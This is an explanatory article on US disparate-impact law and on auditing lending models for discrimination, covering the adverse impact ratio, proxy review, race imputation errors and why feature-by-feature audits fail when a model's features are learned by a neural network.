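# Auditing predictive models for discrimination when their features are learned

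## What does disparate-impact law ask, and what is a learned feature?

Disparate impact is a form of discrimination in United States law. A practice has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face, harms one group more than another and lacks an adequate justification, even if nobody intended the harm. The groups must be defined by a protected trait, meaning a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which a statute forbids discrimination. Many employers, landlords and lenders now use predictive models to help make decisions, and people who audit those models for discrimination take their questions from disparate-impact law. Their usual methods assume that somebody chose the model's inputs and can list them, but nobody can list the inputs this way for a model that scores video interviews or raw bank records.

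### Griggs v. Duke Power

Disparate-impact doctrine began with a case about a power station in Draper, North Carolina. Until 1965, Duke Power employed Black workers there only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the four departments that white workers staffed. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal statute on job discrimination, took effect on July 2, 1965. That day, according to the Supreme Court's 1971 opinion in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (reproduced by FindLaw, 2024), the company began to require new hires outside Labor to hold a high school diploma and pass two aptitude tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. Workers already in Labor could transfer out only with a diploma or, from that September, passing scores on both tests.

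Neither the diploma requirement nor the test requirement mentioned race. But in the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a battery that included the same two tests. Duke Power set its cutoffs near the national median for high school graduates, so the tests alone would have turned away about half of all graduates.

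The Court of Appeals found no racial purpose and let the requirements stand, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Chief Justice Warren Burger was willing to assume that the company meant no harm, since it paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish school. But he held that good intent could not save the requirements, because Congress had aimed the statute at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation." The company had never studied whether a diploma or a test score was related to the work. A vice president testified only that the requirements would generally improve the quality of the workforce. Meanwhile, employees without diplomas continued to do the jobs well and win promotions. Burger concluded that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract."

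Duke Power's old rule confining Black workers to Labor was disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait. The diploma rule was disparate impact. The current text of Title VII covers both. An employer can defend a disparate impact by showing business necessity, meaning that the practice serves a legitimate need of the business, but this is no defense to intentional discrimination. A worker who proves disparate treatment under Title VII can recover damages, while one who proves only disparate impact cannot, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025).

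Discrimination claims about automated decisions usually rely on disparate impact, because it is hard to attribute intent to a model. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, note two possible exceptions. Some lawyers would treat the use of a protected trait as a model input as disparate treatment, and others have begun to ask whether the same could apply to models whose written reasoning seems to express an intention.

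An employer that expects a disparity and corrects for it by race can commit disparate treatment. Title VII expressly forbids adjusting test scores, or using different cutoffs, by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city threw out the results of a promotion exam because of their racial pattern, and candidates who had passed sued. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the candidates, holding that an employer may take such a step only if it has a strong basis in evidence that the disparity was unjustified.

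Critics of the doctrine build on that tension. The Justice Department (2026) contends in a legal opinion that disparate-impact liability encourages employers to discriminate and can even coerce them into it. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, answers that the law protects workers of every race and forbids only disparities that an employer cannot justify. Charlotte Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, from 2021 to 2025. Whether the threat of liability leads to discrimination depends largely on how an employer responds. An employer that drops a requirement the job does not need, as *Griggs* called for, favors nobody by race, but a cautious employer might find it easier to manage hires toward a target number, which does favor people by race.

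### Three steps, and who must prove what

The Congressional Research Service illustrates the whole disparate-impact test with the example of an employer that requires stockroom workers to be at least six feet tall.

The rejected applicants must first show that the height rule excludes far more women than men, and that the rule itself causes the difference. (Title VII requires them to name a particular practice unless the parts of the decision process can't be analyzed separately, an exception that becomes important once a model is involved.) The employer must then prove that the rule is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity," perhaps because workers have to reach the top shelves. Even then, the applicants can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, which is another practice that serves the same need with less disparity, such as providing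 a step stool.

Employers do lose at the middle step. Burrows describes a trucking company that rejected women because of a test, though many of them had driven trucks successfully before. The company had no evidence that the test related to the job, and in 2021 the EEOC secured relief for the women. Employers gather such evidence through test validation, which is a separate subject.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) traces the history of the last step. *Griggs* did not include it. Soon afterwards, some lower courts began to hold that a practice was not "necessary" if an acceptable alternative existed, so employers had to prove that none did. In *Albemarle Paper Company v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court remarked in passing that the complaining party could offer an alternative after the employer had made its case, and that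 remark became the standard framework. The Court made the plaintiff's task much harder in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* in June 1989. Congress reversed course in 1991 by requiring the alternative to follow the law "as it existed on June 4, 1989," the day before *Wards Cove*, but did not specify what that law was.

So there is room for argument over who must look for alternatives. Cen and colleagues read Title VII as putting the burden on the plaintiff. The statute's text plainly supports them on the final step, where the plaintiff demonstrates an alternative and the employer is liable if it refuses to adopt it. Black and colleagues accept that this route exists, but their claim concerns the employer's own burden one step earlier. They argue that it makes little sense to call a model necessary when its developer could have found an equally accurate and less discriminatory one with reasonable effort.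 They can cite 1978 federal guidelines that require an employer who validates a test to also make a reasonable search for alternatives. No Supreme Court decision has settled the point for models.

Housing law adopted much the same test more slowly. The Fair Housing Act covers renting, selling and mortgage lending, and it protects disability and family status as well as the traits in Title VII. All eleven federal appeals courts that had considered the question allowed disparate-impact claims under the Act, and in 2013 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) wrote a three-step test into its regulations. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed, by five votes to four, that the Act allows such claims, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*. The burdens fall in the same order as in employment, as the Congressional Research Service's *Disparate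 Impact Claims Under the Fair Housing Act* explains. The plaintiff must first prove the disparity. The defendant must then prove that the policy is necessary to achieve a valid interest. The plaintiff can still win by proving that an available alternative has less impact and serves the defendant's legitimate needs. Before 2015 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, had instead required the defendant to prove that no such alternative existed.

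The 2015 decision also required "robust causality." The plaintiff must tie a statistical gap to a policy of the defendant's, and courts should dismiss early the cases that fail to do so. Plaintiffs did not often win even before that. Between 1971 and mid-2013, federal appeals courts ruled on the substance of a disparate-impact claim in 92 housing cases, and plaintiffs had a positive outcome in 18, according to one scholar's count cited by the Congressional Research Service.

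Disparate-impact claims have a weaker legal basis in credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits, and courts and regulators have long applied the same three steps. The applicant shows a disparity, the lender shows a legitimate business justification, and the applicant may then offer an alternative. But the Supreme Court has never read the Act to include disparate impact. The test rested largely on Regulation B, which implements the Act and which, until July 2026, stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" for credit, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Federal agencies abandoned disparate impact altogether in 2025 and 2026, but the statutes remain, private plaintiffs can still sue in areas where the theory is well established, such as jobs and housing, and states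 including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep their own strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

### The adverse impact ratio

All three versions of the test begin with a disparity, so somebody has to measure one. The commonest measure is the adverse impact ratio, a protected group's selection rate divided by the comparison group's. Say a lender approves 42% of applicants from one group and 60% from another:

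adverse impact ratio = 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70

A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates. Here the first group's applicants get loans at seven-tenths of the rate of the second group's.

The usual benchmark is four-fifths, or 0.80. It comes from federal employment guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), under which enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The lender in the example falls short, and would have to approve 48% of the first group or lower the second group's rate to meet the benchmark.

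The regulations treat the 80% figure less strictly than the Congressional Research Service suggests when it says they generally require a claimant to show it. Smaller differences can count as adverse impact when they are significant both statistically and practically, or when an employer has discouraged some groups from applying. Larger differences may not count when they are based on small numbers. Agencies use the benchmark to sort cases, but Title VII contains no such figure, and a court can find a disparate impact when the ratio is above 80% or decline to find one when it is below.

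A fixed threshold for the ratio of approval rates makes a poor legal test because it doesn't account for the number of applicants. Take the same rates, 42% and 60%, with fifty applicants in each group, or 21 approvals against 30. The gap is about 1.8 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the swings that chance produces), and a lender with no underlying disparity would show a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. With a thousand applicants in each group, the ratio is still 0.70, but the gap is eight standard errors and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. If a very large lender approves 57% and 60%, with 50,000 applicants in each group, its ratio of 0.95 is well above the benchmark, yet the gap is more than nine standard errors. A significance test cannot determine whether a gap of three percentage points matters in practice.

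The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 95% of one group and 99% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.96, which is close to parity, but applicants in the first group are five times as likely to be refused.

### Two lenders

Disparate-impact law developed around requirements that a person could state in a sentence, such as a diploma or a minimum height. Many predictive models still use inputs that are this easy to state. A lender might score each applicant on twenty variables, such as debt-to-income ratio, months since the last late payment and number of open accounts. Someone at the lender chose to include debt-to-income ratio and decided how to calculate it. Each of the twenty variables is a specified feature, a model input that a person defined and named. In the simplest version, the model multiplies each variable by a weight set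 in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of default.

A second lender asks applicants to share two years of bank transactions. One applicant's record might run to three thousand lines, each with a date, an amount and a short text identifying the merchant. The lender feeds the whole record into a large neural network, called the backbone, instead of calculating a debt-to-income ratio. The backbone turns the record into a list of fixed length, say 512 numbers, called the applicant's representation or embedding. A much smaller model, the head, computes the score from these numbers. The head can be as simple as the first lender's model, multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results.

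The backbone is trained before it processes any loan applications. In this stage, called pretraining, a developer typically collects the transaction histories of millions of account holders, hides some of the entries and trains the network to fill them in. Predicting the hidden entries well requires some information about regularities in people's finances, such as wages that arrive every second Friday, rent that leaves on the first, or a balance that runs low in the last week of the month. The network learns to encode whatever improves its predictions, without anyone specifying what to look for. The lender then trains the head on its own past loans to predict repayment or default. It may leave the backbone unchanged or adjust it too, which is called fine-tuning.

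A developer who has gone to this expense will want to reuse the backbone. The same network might feed one head that flags fraud, another that sets credit limits and a third that picks customers for a marketing campaign. A foundation model is a model pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks in this way. The best-known examples are large language models, which are pretrained on text. An employer can apply one to résumés much as the second lender applies its backbone to transactions, and hospitals can do the same with models pretrained on medical images.

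Each of the 512 numbers is a learned feature, a quantity that training constructed from raw data, whereas a specified feature is one that a person defined. If software counts an applicant's overdrafts over the past ninety days from the same bank records, that count is a specified feature, because somebody decided to count overdrafts and chose ninety days. A lender's twenty named variables also remain specified features when a complicated algorithm combines them in ways nobody foresaw, because people picked those variables. Many real systems will use both kinds, with a handful of named variables alongside a learned representation.

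Sometimes one of the 512 numbers tracks something recognizable, but nothing in the training requires this, so an analyst may not be able to label the numbers one at a time. If the head is a simple weighted sum, one could rotate the whole representation, so that each new number is a blend of all the old ones, and rotate the head's weights to match. Every applicant would get exactly the same score as before. The information is in the list as a whole, and how it is spread over the individual numbers is partly accidental.

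The raw input is also far larger than a form with twenty boxes. Even twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million possible combinations of answers, and each further question doubles that number. Cen and colleagues say this growth makes it harder for auditors to choose which cases to test, now that decision-makers are moving from short lists of features to unstructured text and video.

Suppose both lenders approve 42% of one group and 60% of another. Both have an adverse impact ratio of 0.70, which a plaintiff can calculate from the decisions and the applicants' group membership without knowing how either model works. The later steps of a disparate-impact case can also be described without mentioning features. Cen and colleagues represent a contested model as a point on a graph whose axes are disparity and prediction error. The plaintiff's first showing establishes the model's disparity,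 and the business necessity defense establishes its error. A less discriminatory alternative is then any model with less disparity and no more error. Auditors of the first lender have nonetheless always started with the features, because they had a list of twenty names to read.

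## How do auditors examine models whose inputs people chose?

Lenders have the most practice at auditing models for discrimination. Fair lending law has applied to them for about fifty years, and for most of that time they have scored applicants by formula. Bank examinations are confidential, so outsiders knew little about these audits until *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reported interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators who had done them.

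The researchers approached more than a hundred people through their own contacts and referrals. The interviews lasted up to an hour, with different questions for each profession, and the researchers sorted 38 hours of recordings into themes. They spoke to nobody from a small institution or a state regulator, and people who work in compliance may describe it favorably. The interviews therefore show which practices exist and why people think they exist, but not how many lenders follow each one. They also predate the July 2026 change to Regulation B.

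### Reading the list

A lender typically starts by rating a new model's risk. Models that approve or price loans rank high because their output directly affects customers, so they get the fullest testing. Models that affect customers less directly get a lighter check.

The next step is variable review, in which someone checks the model's inputs one by one for protected traits and their proxies. A proxy is an input that stands in for a protected trait, as a ZIP code can stand in for race where neighborhoods are segregated. In the qualitative part of the review, a person reads the names of the lender's twenty variables, looks for protected traits and obvious proxies, and considers whether each variable has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. In the quantitative part, an analyst measures how closely each variable correlates with a protected trait. A former regulator told Black and colleagues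 that institutions often keep the results as colored lists. Modelers may not use red variables, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit.

Lenders do this mainly to avoid disparate treatment, though some also rely on it to avoid further work. One bank lawyer said the bank often ran no statistical tests on a model whose inputs were ordinary credit data, partly because the bank wasn't sure what it would change.

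### Measuring disparity and looking for another model

Most lenders in the study then test their high-risk models for disparate impact. They calculate adverse impact ratios or standardized mean differences (the gap between two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores) and check whether a gap is statistically and practically significant. Regulators never prescribed a measure or a threshold, so lenders chose their own. One institution compares the gap between a model's predicted default rates for Black and white borrowers with the historical gap, and considers the model low risk if the predicted gap is no wider. The institution therefore treats the historical gap as acceptable, even if earlier discrimination helped produce it.

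The tests cover fewer traits than the law protects. An engineer said that credit models were mostly tested for discrimination by race and sex, and that firms had little interest in the other protected traits because regulators seemed satisfied.

When a model fails a disparity test, the lender looks for a less discriminatory alternative, usually by drop-one analysis. An analyst removes one input, retrains the model on the rest, records the new accuracy and disparity, then puts the input back and repeats the process with the next one. Suppose the original model has an adverse impact ratio of 0.70. Without "months at current address," the ratio might rise to 0.74 while accuracy barely changes, which would make the model without that input a candidate to replace the original.

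With twenty inputs, drop-one analysis produces twenty alternative models. But there are 190 ways to remove two inputs, and more than a million subsets of the twenty, so the analysis tests only a tiny share of the models the lender could build from its own list. Inputs also overlap, so when an analyst removes one, retraining can shift weight onto others that carry much the same information and leave the disparity about where it was. One engineer called the technique "an old school method" that no longer works, and most interviewees thought complex models needed something newer, but it was still the main method most of them reported. A few described lenders that build thousands of candidate models with different design choices and pick the fairest of those whose performance falls within a tolerance of 1–2%. Other methods optimize for lower disparity directly, but many lenders fear that using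 group data in training would itself be disparate treatment.

The result of a lender's search depends on how much accuracy the lender will give up, whatever search method it uses. Some companies would accept no loss. A vendor recalled modelers who argued that a change of one millionth in a standard accuracy measure was meaningful. Another interviewee found this hard to reconcile with how lenders treat aging models, which they may allow to lose 2.5% or 5% of their performance before retraining them. The comparison isn't exact, since lenders tolerate aging models partly because retraining costs money, but it weakens the claim that any loss of accuracy, however small, harms the business. Executives usually make the final decision, and a fair lending team can only advise them.

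Many lenders have also made the search harder by dividing the work. The people who build a model never see data on applicants' race or sex, which a separate team holds and uses to run the tests. This separation helps a lender show that nobody put race into the model. But one engineer said that the builders might be told only to change the model, without seeing the analysis they would need to work out how. One institution gives its builders an automated tool that returns rough estimates of disparity. It limits the number of runs because someone who tried 150 variations could use the results to infer the demographic data. Other firms have begun to let one team do both jobs, first choosing the best-performing model and then testing it for disparity.

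Interviewees mostly said that lenders do any of this because of regulators, not the threat of lawsuits. Bank regulators can examine lenders routinely, without suspecting a problem, whereas the EEOC, which covers employment, acts almost entirely on complaints. "We go through fair lending exams all the time," said one lawyer, whose institution documented its searches for alternatives chiefly to avoid an unpleasant exam. A vendor familiar with the insurance industry, which had no such requirement, saw no regular testing there.

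Supervision produced paperwork as well as better models. A participant who had been both a regulator and an engineer said that many institutions wanted "a credible performance" of a search, which is easier than an effective search. Supervision also depends on who runs the agencies. Before it changed Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, had already announced that it would stop basing bias reviews on statistical evidence alone. If the interviewees are right that supervision drove this work, lenders now have much less reason to do it.

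### Guessing race from a name and an address

An auditor can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. Mortgage lenders must ask applicants about race, but federal rules generally bar other lenders from asking, according to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026). Black and colleagues say that lenders do have an option to collect this information, but that regulators have given them a reason not to by accepting estimates of race.

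The estimates are called imputed group membership. The usual method for race, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with census figures on the race of people who share the applicant's surname and adjusts them for where the applicant lives:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (the sum of the same product over all races)

Suppose that 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and that 0.03% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its white residents live in the applicant's area. The two products are 0.4 × 0.0003 = 0.00012 and 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006. The first is two-thirds of the total, so the method gives the applicant a 67% probability of being Black. An auditor can use that probability as a weight or assign the applicant the most likely race.

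The multiplication is valid only if surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. They are often related, because relatives who share a name live near one another. In 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered the auto lender Ally to pay $80 million to borrowers in a case that relied on imputed race. Republican staff of a House committee later called the approach junk science.

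Xin and colleagues tested a version of the race imputation method that also uses first names. North Carolina's voter file records voters' self-reported race, so the researchers could compare it with the imputed race for 1.85 million people. They matched each voter to the average car insurance premium quoted for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. Then they estimated the premium gap between Black and white voters twice, once with each measure of race.

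About 74% of the people whom the method labeled Black had reported that they were Black, which sounds respectable. But it found only 65% of the Black voters and labeled most of the others white. Such errors blend the groups together. An auditor who averages premiums over everyone labeled Black is really computing a weighted mixture:

average for a label = sum over true groups of (share of the label's members who belong to the group) × (the group's true average)

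By reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters did. If the labeling errors were unrelated to premiums, the people labeled Black would average about $2.08 above the true white average. The people labeled white would average about $0.37 above it, since more than a tenth of them are Black, so the measured gap would shrink to $1.71.

The gap that the researchers actually found with imputed race was $3.42, larger than the true one. Errors in imputed race are not random. The method tends to assign people to the race that predominates where they live, so it is likely to miss a Black voter in a mostly white ZIP code and to mislabel a white voter in a mostly Black one. Premiums vary by ZIP code too. The label therefore picks up some of the difference between neighborhoods, and in this case that more than offset the shrinkage. Statistical controls reduced the gap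 but did not remove the error:

| Factors held constant | Black–white gap, reported race | Black–white gap, imputed race |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Age and sex | $2.55 | $3.26 |
| Age, sex, and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment | $1.74 | $2.27 |

For Hispanic and Asian voters, the gaps measured without controls were instead slightly too small. Earlier studies of mortgages also found errors in both directions. The North Carolina premiums vary only by ZIP code, age and sex, which probably makes location matter more than it would for a loan that depends on a person's own finances. The size of the error therefore won't carry over to other audits, but any auditor who doesn't have some people's true race to check against can't tell whether the measured gap is too large or too small.

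The same arithmetic applies to an adverse impact ratio. The lender that approves 42% of one group and 60% of another has a ratio of 0.70. Suppose 26% of applicants labeled as the first group belong to the second, and 11% of those labeled as the second belong to the first, which are roughly the error rates in North Carolina. If approvals are otherwise unrelated to the errors, the lender will measure approval rates of about 47% and 58%. Its measured ratio will be 0.80, so it will appear to meet the four-fifths benchmark.

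### Removing race and its proxies

In 2019 a man complained that his Apple Card credit line was twenty times his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, answered that its algorithms "do not know your gender." Gillis argues in *The Input Fallacy* (2022) that this kind of defense no longer means much, because a model can recover a protected trait from other data about a person.

Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, built a hypothetical mortgage lender using about 3,000 real applications from Boston in 1990. Each had more than forty variables, including the applicant's debts, credit history and job. The records don't include later defaults, so she simulated them by fitting a model without race to the lenders' decisions to approve or reject applicants and rescaling its output to match default rates from other research. Then she trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of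 many decision trees, on 2,000 applicants and examined its predictions for 2,000 others.

For her first test, which did not need the simulated defaults, she removed applicants' ages from the data and tried to predict from the remaining variables whether each applicant was older than the local median. She then did the same for marital status. She measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen nonmember. Her models scored 0.84 for age and 0.90 for marital status, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. She seems to have removed only the trait she was predicting, which may inflate the scores, since one protected trait can help to predict another. Even so, these were mostly conventional mortgage variables, and a lender with richer data could probably predict these traits more accurately. The scores show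 that the information was available, but not that a model trained to predict default would use it.

Removing race can also widen a disparity. In a second, artificial example, Gillis assumed that ability is equally distributed across races and lowers the risk of default, but that colleges discriminate against minority applicants. The lender sees only whether a borrower attended college. A model without race treats not attending college the same way for everyone, so it overestimates the risk of minority borrowers. A model with race can learn that college attendance is a poorer guide to their ability, which brings the two groups' predicted risks closer together. But where a protected trait is related to default, including it would probably widen the gap. Gillis argues that nobody can tell which will happen by looking at the list of inputs.

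Gillis then took variable review further than most lenders would, removing race and the ten variables most closely correlated with it. The gap between the median predicted risk of white and minority borrowers narrowed but didn't close. Part of the narrowing had little to do with race, because a model with fewer inputs distinguishes less sharply between borrowers in general. She attributes the remaining gap to combinations of variables that together predict race, which a reviewer would miss by checking correlations one at a time. That is plausible, but her result does not prove it, because if the groups differ in debt or income, a gap would remain even in a model that did not infer race. Her simulated defaults are also based on loan officers' decisions from 1990, so they may reflect any bias those officers had.

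A regulator could go further and allow only approved inputs. Proposals of this kind include the Input Accountability Test. Gillis found that a model restricted to a few traditional variables was less accurate. Such a model would also not help people who lack adequate traditional credit data. In 2010, about 11% of American adults had no credit record, and another 8% had one too thin or too old to score. Some of them could have shown that they paid their rent on time if lenders had been allowed to consider rent payments.

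### Testing what comes out

Gillis proposes that regulators focus on a model's outputs. A lender would first settle on its inputs and pricing formula. The regulator would then apply the formula to a set of hypothetical borrowers and compare the prices for different groups. It could keep the set secret so that the lender could not tune the model to pass. Because the formula exists before anyone gets a loan, the regulator could run this test before any borrower is harmed.

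A difference in prices isn't necessarily discrimination, and Gillis offers two ways to interpret one. In the first, the regulator compares borrowers who are similarly situated, such as those with the same income and debt. The result depends almost entirely on which characteristics the regulator decides to hold constant. Hardly any disparity will remain if it includes every variable that predicts default, and most lenders will fail the test if it includes very few. The lender's formula could still use other inputs, such as rent payments, provided they did not create too large a price gap between similar borrowers.

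Alternatively, the regulator could compare the new model with whatever it replaces. In 2019 the CFPB published such a comparison for Upstart, an online lender. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a hypothetical traditional model and charged 16% lower rates on average. Those figures combine all applicants, so they don't show whether the gap between groups widened or narrowed, which a fair lending test would have to measure. Gillis also warns that existing practice is a low standard if regulators never raise it.

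Lenders already calculate disparities, so her proposal mainly changes who runs the test, when they run it, and how much depends on the result. The test doesn't require a definition of a proxy, but it does require the race of each hypothetical borrower. A regulator could get that from mortgage records, where applicants report it themselves. But those records don't include bank transactions, so the regulator would need another source of test cases for a lender that scores two years of them. A lender also can't work out what to change from a price disparity alone, and a court can't identify which policy caused it.

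Variable review still has some uses. A lender with a documented list of inputs can prove that its software never received race and that two applicants who differ only in recorded race would get the same score, whereas a loan officer who has met an applicant cannot prove that race played no part in the decision. The review also makes someone give a reason for each variable while it is still easy to remove, and those reasons are kept on file in case the lender has to justify a disparity. The qualitative part of the review doesn't require data on anyone's race, so errors in imputing race can't affect it. The reviewer does need to know what each input means, which is easy for an input such as "months since the last late payment."

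## What fails when the features are learned?

The second lender's list of inputs contains 512 unnamed columns of numbers. Nobody can judge whether column 213 has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, because nobody decided what it would measure. A reviewer can still do the rest of the usual audit, since calculating correlations and retraining the model with one column removed at a time don't require names. But the results can be badly misleading, and they can differ between two models that give every applicant the same score.

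### Banks already use learned features

Nubank, a digital bank based in São Paulo, makes credit decisions with a model much like the second lender's. Its engineers describe the model, nuFormer, in *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025).

The bank's software converts each transaction into tokens, the network's units of input. One token gives the direction of the payment, another places the amount in one of 21 bands, and three more give the month, the day and the weekday. The text description follows, split into word fragments. A transaction takes about 14 tokens on average, so the network's limit of 2,048 tokens covers roughly 145 transactions. If the bank wrote out each transaction as ordinary text, only about 37 would fit.

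Nubank pretrains the network to predict the next token in a customer's history, much as developers pretrain a language model on text. The larger of two versions has 330 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and represents a customer's history as 1,024 numbers.

Nubank also kept its 291 specified features, including credit bureau scores and average spending over a given period. A second network condenses these into a list of numbers, and a final network combines that list with the transaction network's to estimate the probability that the customer will be 65 days late on a payment six months later. Nubank trains all the parts together on past defaults, so the transaction network adapts to complement the specified features. Braithwaite and colleagues call this joint fusion.

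The engineers tested nuFormer on two million records against the bank's existing model, which used only the 291 specified features. NuFormer's AUC was 1.25% higher in relative terms. If the old model had scored 0.800, for example, the new one would have scored 0.810. The engineers said this was three times the usual gain from a successful new model. Nubank now uses nuFormer for all of its customers in one market, more than 100 million people, partly to predict who would default if the bank raised their credit limit. Nubank (2026) credited the model with a 70% reduction in risk "for an equivalent population," but did not explain the calculation.

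Specified features still matter a great deal in this system. In a smaller experiment, a model with only the specified features predicted default better than one with only the transactions, and a model with both did better than either. A reviewer at Nubank could therefore still read a list of named features, but deleting one might achieve little. Braithwaite and colleagues could remove 90% of the hand-built transaction features that the network had made redundant with no loss of performance. A lender that deletes its overdraft count to reduce a disparity may find that the network has reconstructed the count from the raw records. The engineers measured only accuracy, so it is an inference that the disparity would also survive.

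In a company blog post, Braithwaite and Udagawa describe finding features that "may not be obvious to data scientists" as an advantage of such networks. These features may not be obvious to an auditor either, and the auditor must also explain them to a regulator or a court.

Revolut, a financial technology company based in London, has built a more general backbone. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) pretrained it on 24 billion events from the records of 26 million users in 111 countries. The events include payments, stock trades, movements through the app and messages from the company. They used the fill-in method, hiding single tokens, whole events or every value of a chosen field.

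They then adapted the same backbone to six tasks, including credit scoring, fraud detection and predicting which customers would be profitable. One method freezes the backbone and fits a linear model to the representation, which takes a couple of minutes. The other, a light form of fine-tuning, trains additional weights amounting to 2–4% of the model's size.

With fine-tuning, the largest version of PRAGMA had a credit-scoring AUC 12.4% higher than Revolut's comparison model. Little of this gain came from fine-tuning, which improved on a linear model on the frozen backbone by only 1.5%. A lender can therefore get most of the benefit by adding a model as simple as the first lender's to the frozen backbone. PRAGMA is weaker evidence of lending practice than nuFormer because Ostroukhov and colleagues tested its credit scoring only on past data and withheld absolute scores as commercially sensitive.

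Payment networks are developing the same technology for other purposes. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a Visa model whose representations help detect abnormal card activity and recommend products.

Neither the nuFormer paper nor the PRAGMA paper reports a fairness test. Both report how much accuracy the learned features added, but not who gained or lost credit. Braithwaite and colleagues describe software that monitors every input field for changes over time, and checks that keep future information out of the training data, but they don't compare scores or approvals between groups. Ostroukhov and colleagues acknowledge that regulation can limit "which features can be used for certain decisions," but don't explain how to apply such a limit to a list of learned numbers. Either company may have tested for disparities without publishing the results, and neither developed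 its model mainly for the American market.

### The same scores from different features

An auditor could check the first lender's twenty variables by flagging any variable that correlates strongly with race and testing what happens without it. The same method can fail when the auditor has only columns of numbers, and a small invented example shows why.

Suppose a lender has 100 features, statistically independent of one another, each with an average of zero and a variance of one. Feature 1 is a legitimate measure of ability to repay. Feature 100 is a perfect marker of group membership, equal to +1 for half of the applicants and −1 for the other half. The lender's score is

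score = x₁ − ½x₁₀₀

Both groups have the same average ability to repay, so the marker produces the whole one-point gap between them. The group marked +1 averages −0.5 and the other group averages +0.5. Variable review removes this gap. The reviewer finds the marker, whose correlation with group membership is 1, and the lender drops it.

Now suppose the lender replaces the 100 features with 100 blends, each of which adds or subtracts every original feature in equal measure:

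z = ±0.1x₁ ± 0.1x₂ ± … ± 0.1x₁₀₀

If each blend uses a different, suitably chosen pattern of plus and minus signs, the new features are also uncorrelated with one another and have a variance of one. The transformation is a rotation, and its coefficients form an orthogonal matrix. It loses no information, because the lender can recover any original feature by adding up the blends with suitable signs and multiplying by 0.1.

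The lender can also compute exactly the same score for every applicant from the blends, using weights of ±0.15 for fifty of them and ±0.05 for the other fifty. The gap between the groups is therefore still one point.

A reviewer who checks the 100 blends one by one finds that each has a correlation of either 0.1 or -0.1 with group membership. Any threshold on the size of the correlation will therefore pass all 100 or fail all 100, and many reviewers would pass correlations this small.

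Drop-one analysis also fails, because each blend holds only 1% of the marker's variance. When the analyst removes one, the other 99 still hold 99%. Combined with the right signs, they give an estimate of about +0.99 for one group and −0.99 for the other, with a typical error of 0.1, which is enough to identify nearly everyone's group. Removing one of the fifty blends with larger weights lowers the model's gap between the groups to 0.97, while removing one of the others raises it to 1.01. Refitting the linear model doesn't help, because the blends are uncorrelated and the best weights for the remaining 99 stay the same.

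| | Original features | Rotated features |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strongest correlation of any one feature with group | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Marker's variance still recoverable after dropping one feature | 0% (dropping the marker) | 99% (dropping any blend) |
| Gap after dropping that feature | 0 | 0.97 or 1.01 |

If an analyst kept going and dropped 33 of the blends with larger weights, the gap would shrink to 0.01. But this would also discard much of the legitimate information, because every blend contains some of it along with some of the marker. The remaining score would have a correlation of only 0.71 with ability to repay. When the lender drops the marker from the original list, the remaining score is ability to repay, so the correlation is 1.

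When features are learned, the result of testing a single coordinate (one number in a representation) depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Two versions of a model can use different axes and still approve the same people. An auditor who tests one feature at a time would reject the version that holds a marker of a protected trait in one coordinate, but would probably pass the version that spreads the marker across several. In ordinary variable review, people fix the axes when they define the inputs, but nobody does so for a learned representation. An auditor can avoid the problem by using a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the trait from all the coordinates together. It can recover the marker equally well from either version.

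### How far the example applies to real networks

Real data rarely contains a perfect marker or 100 independent features, so the example's exact percentages won't carry over to a real model.

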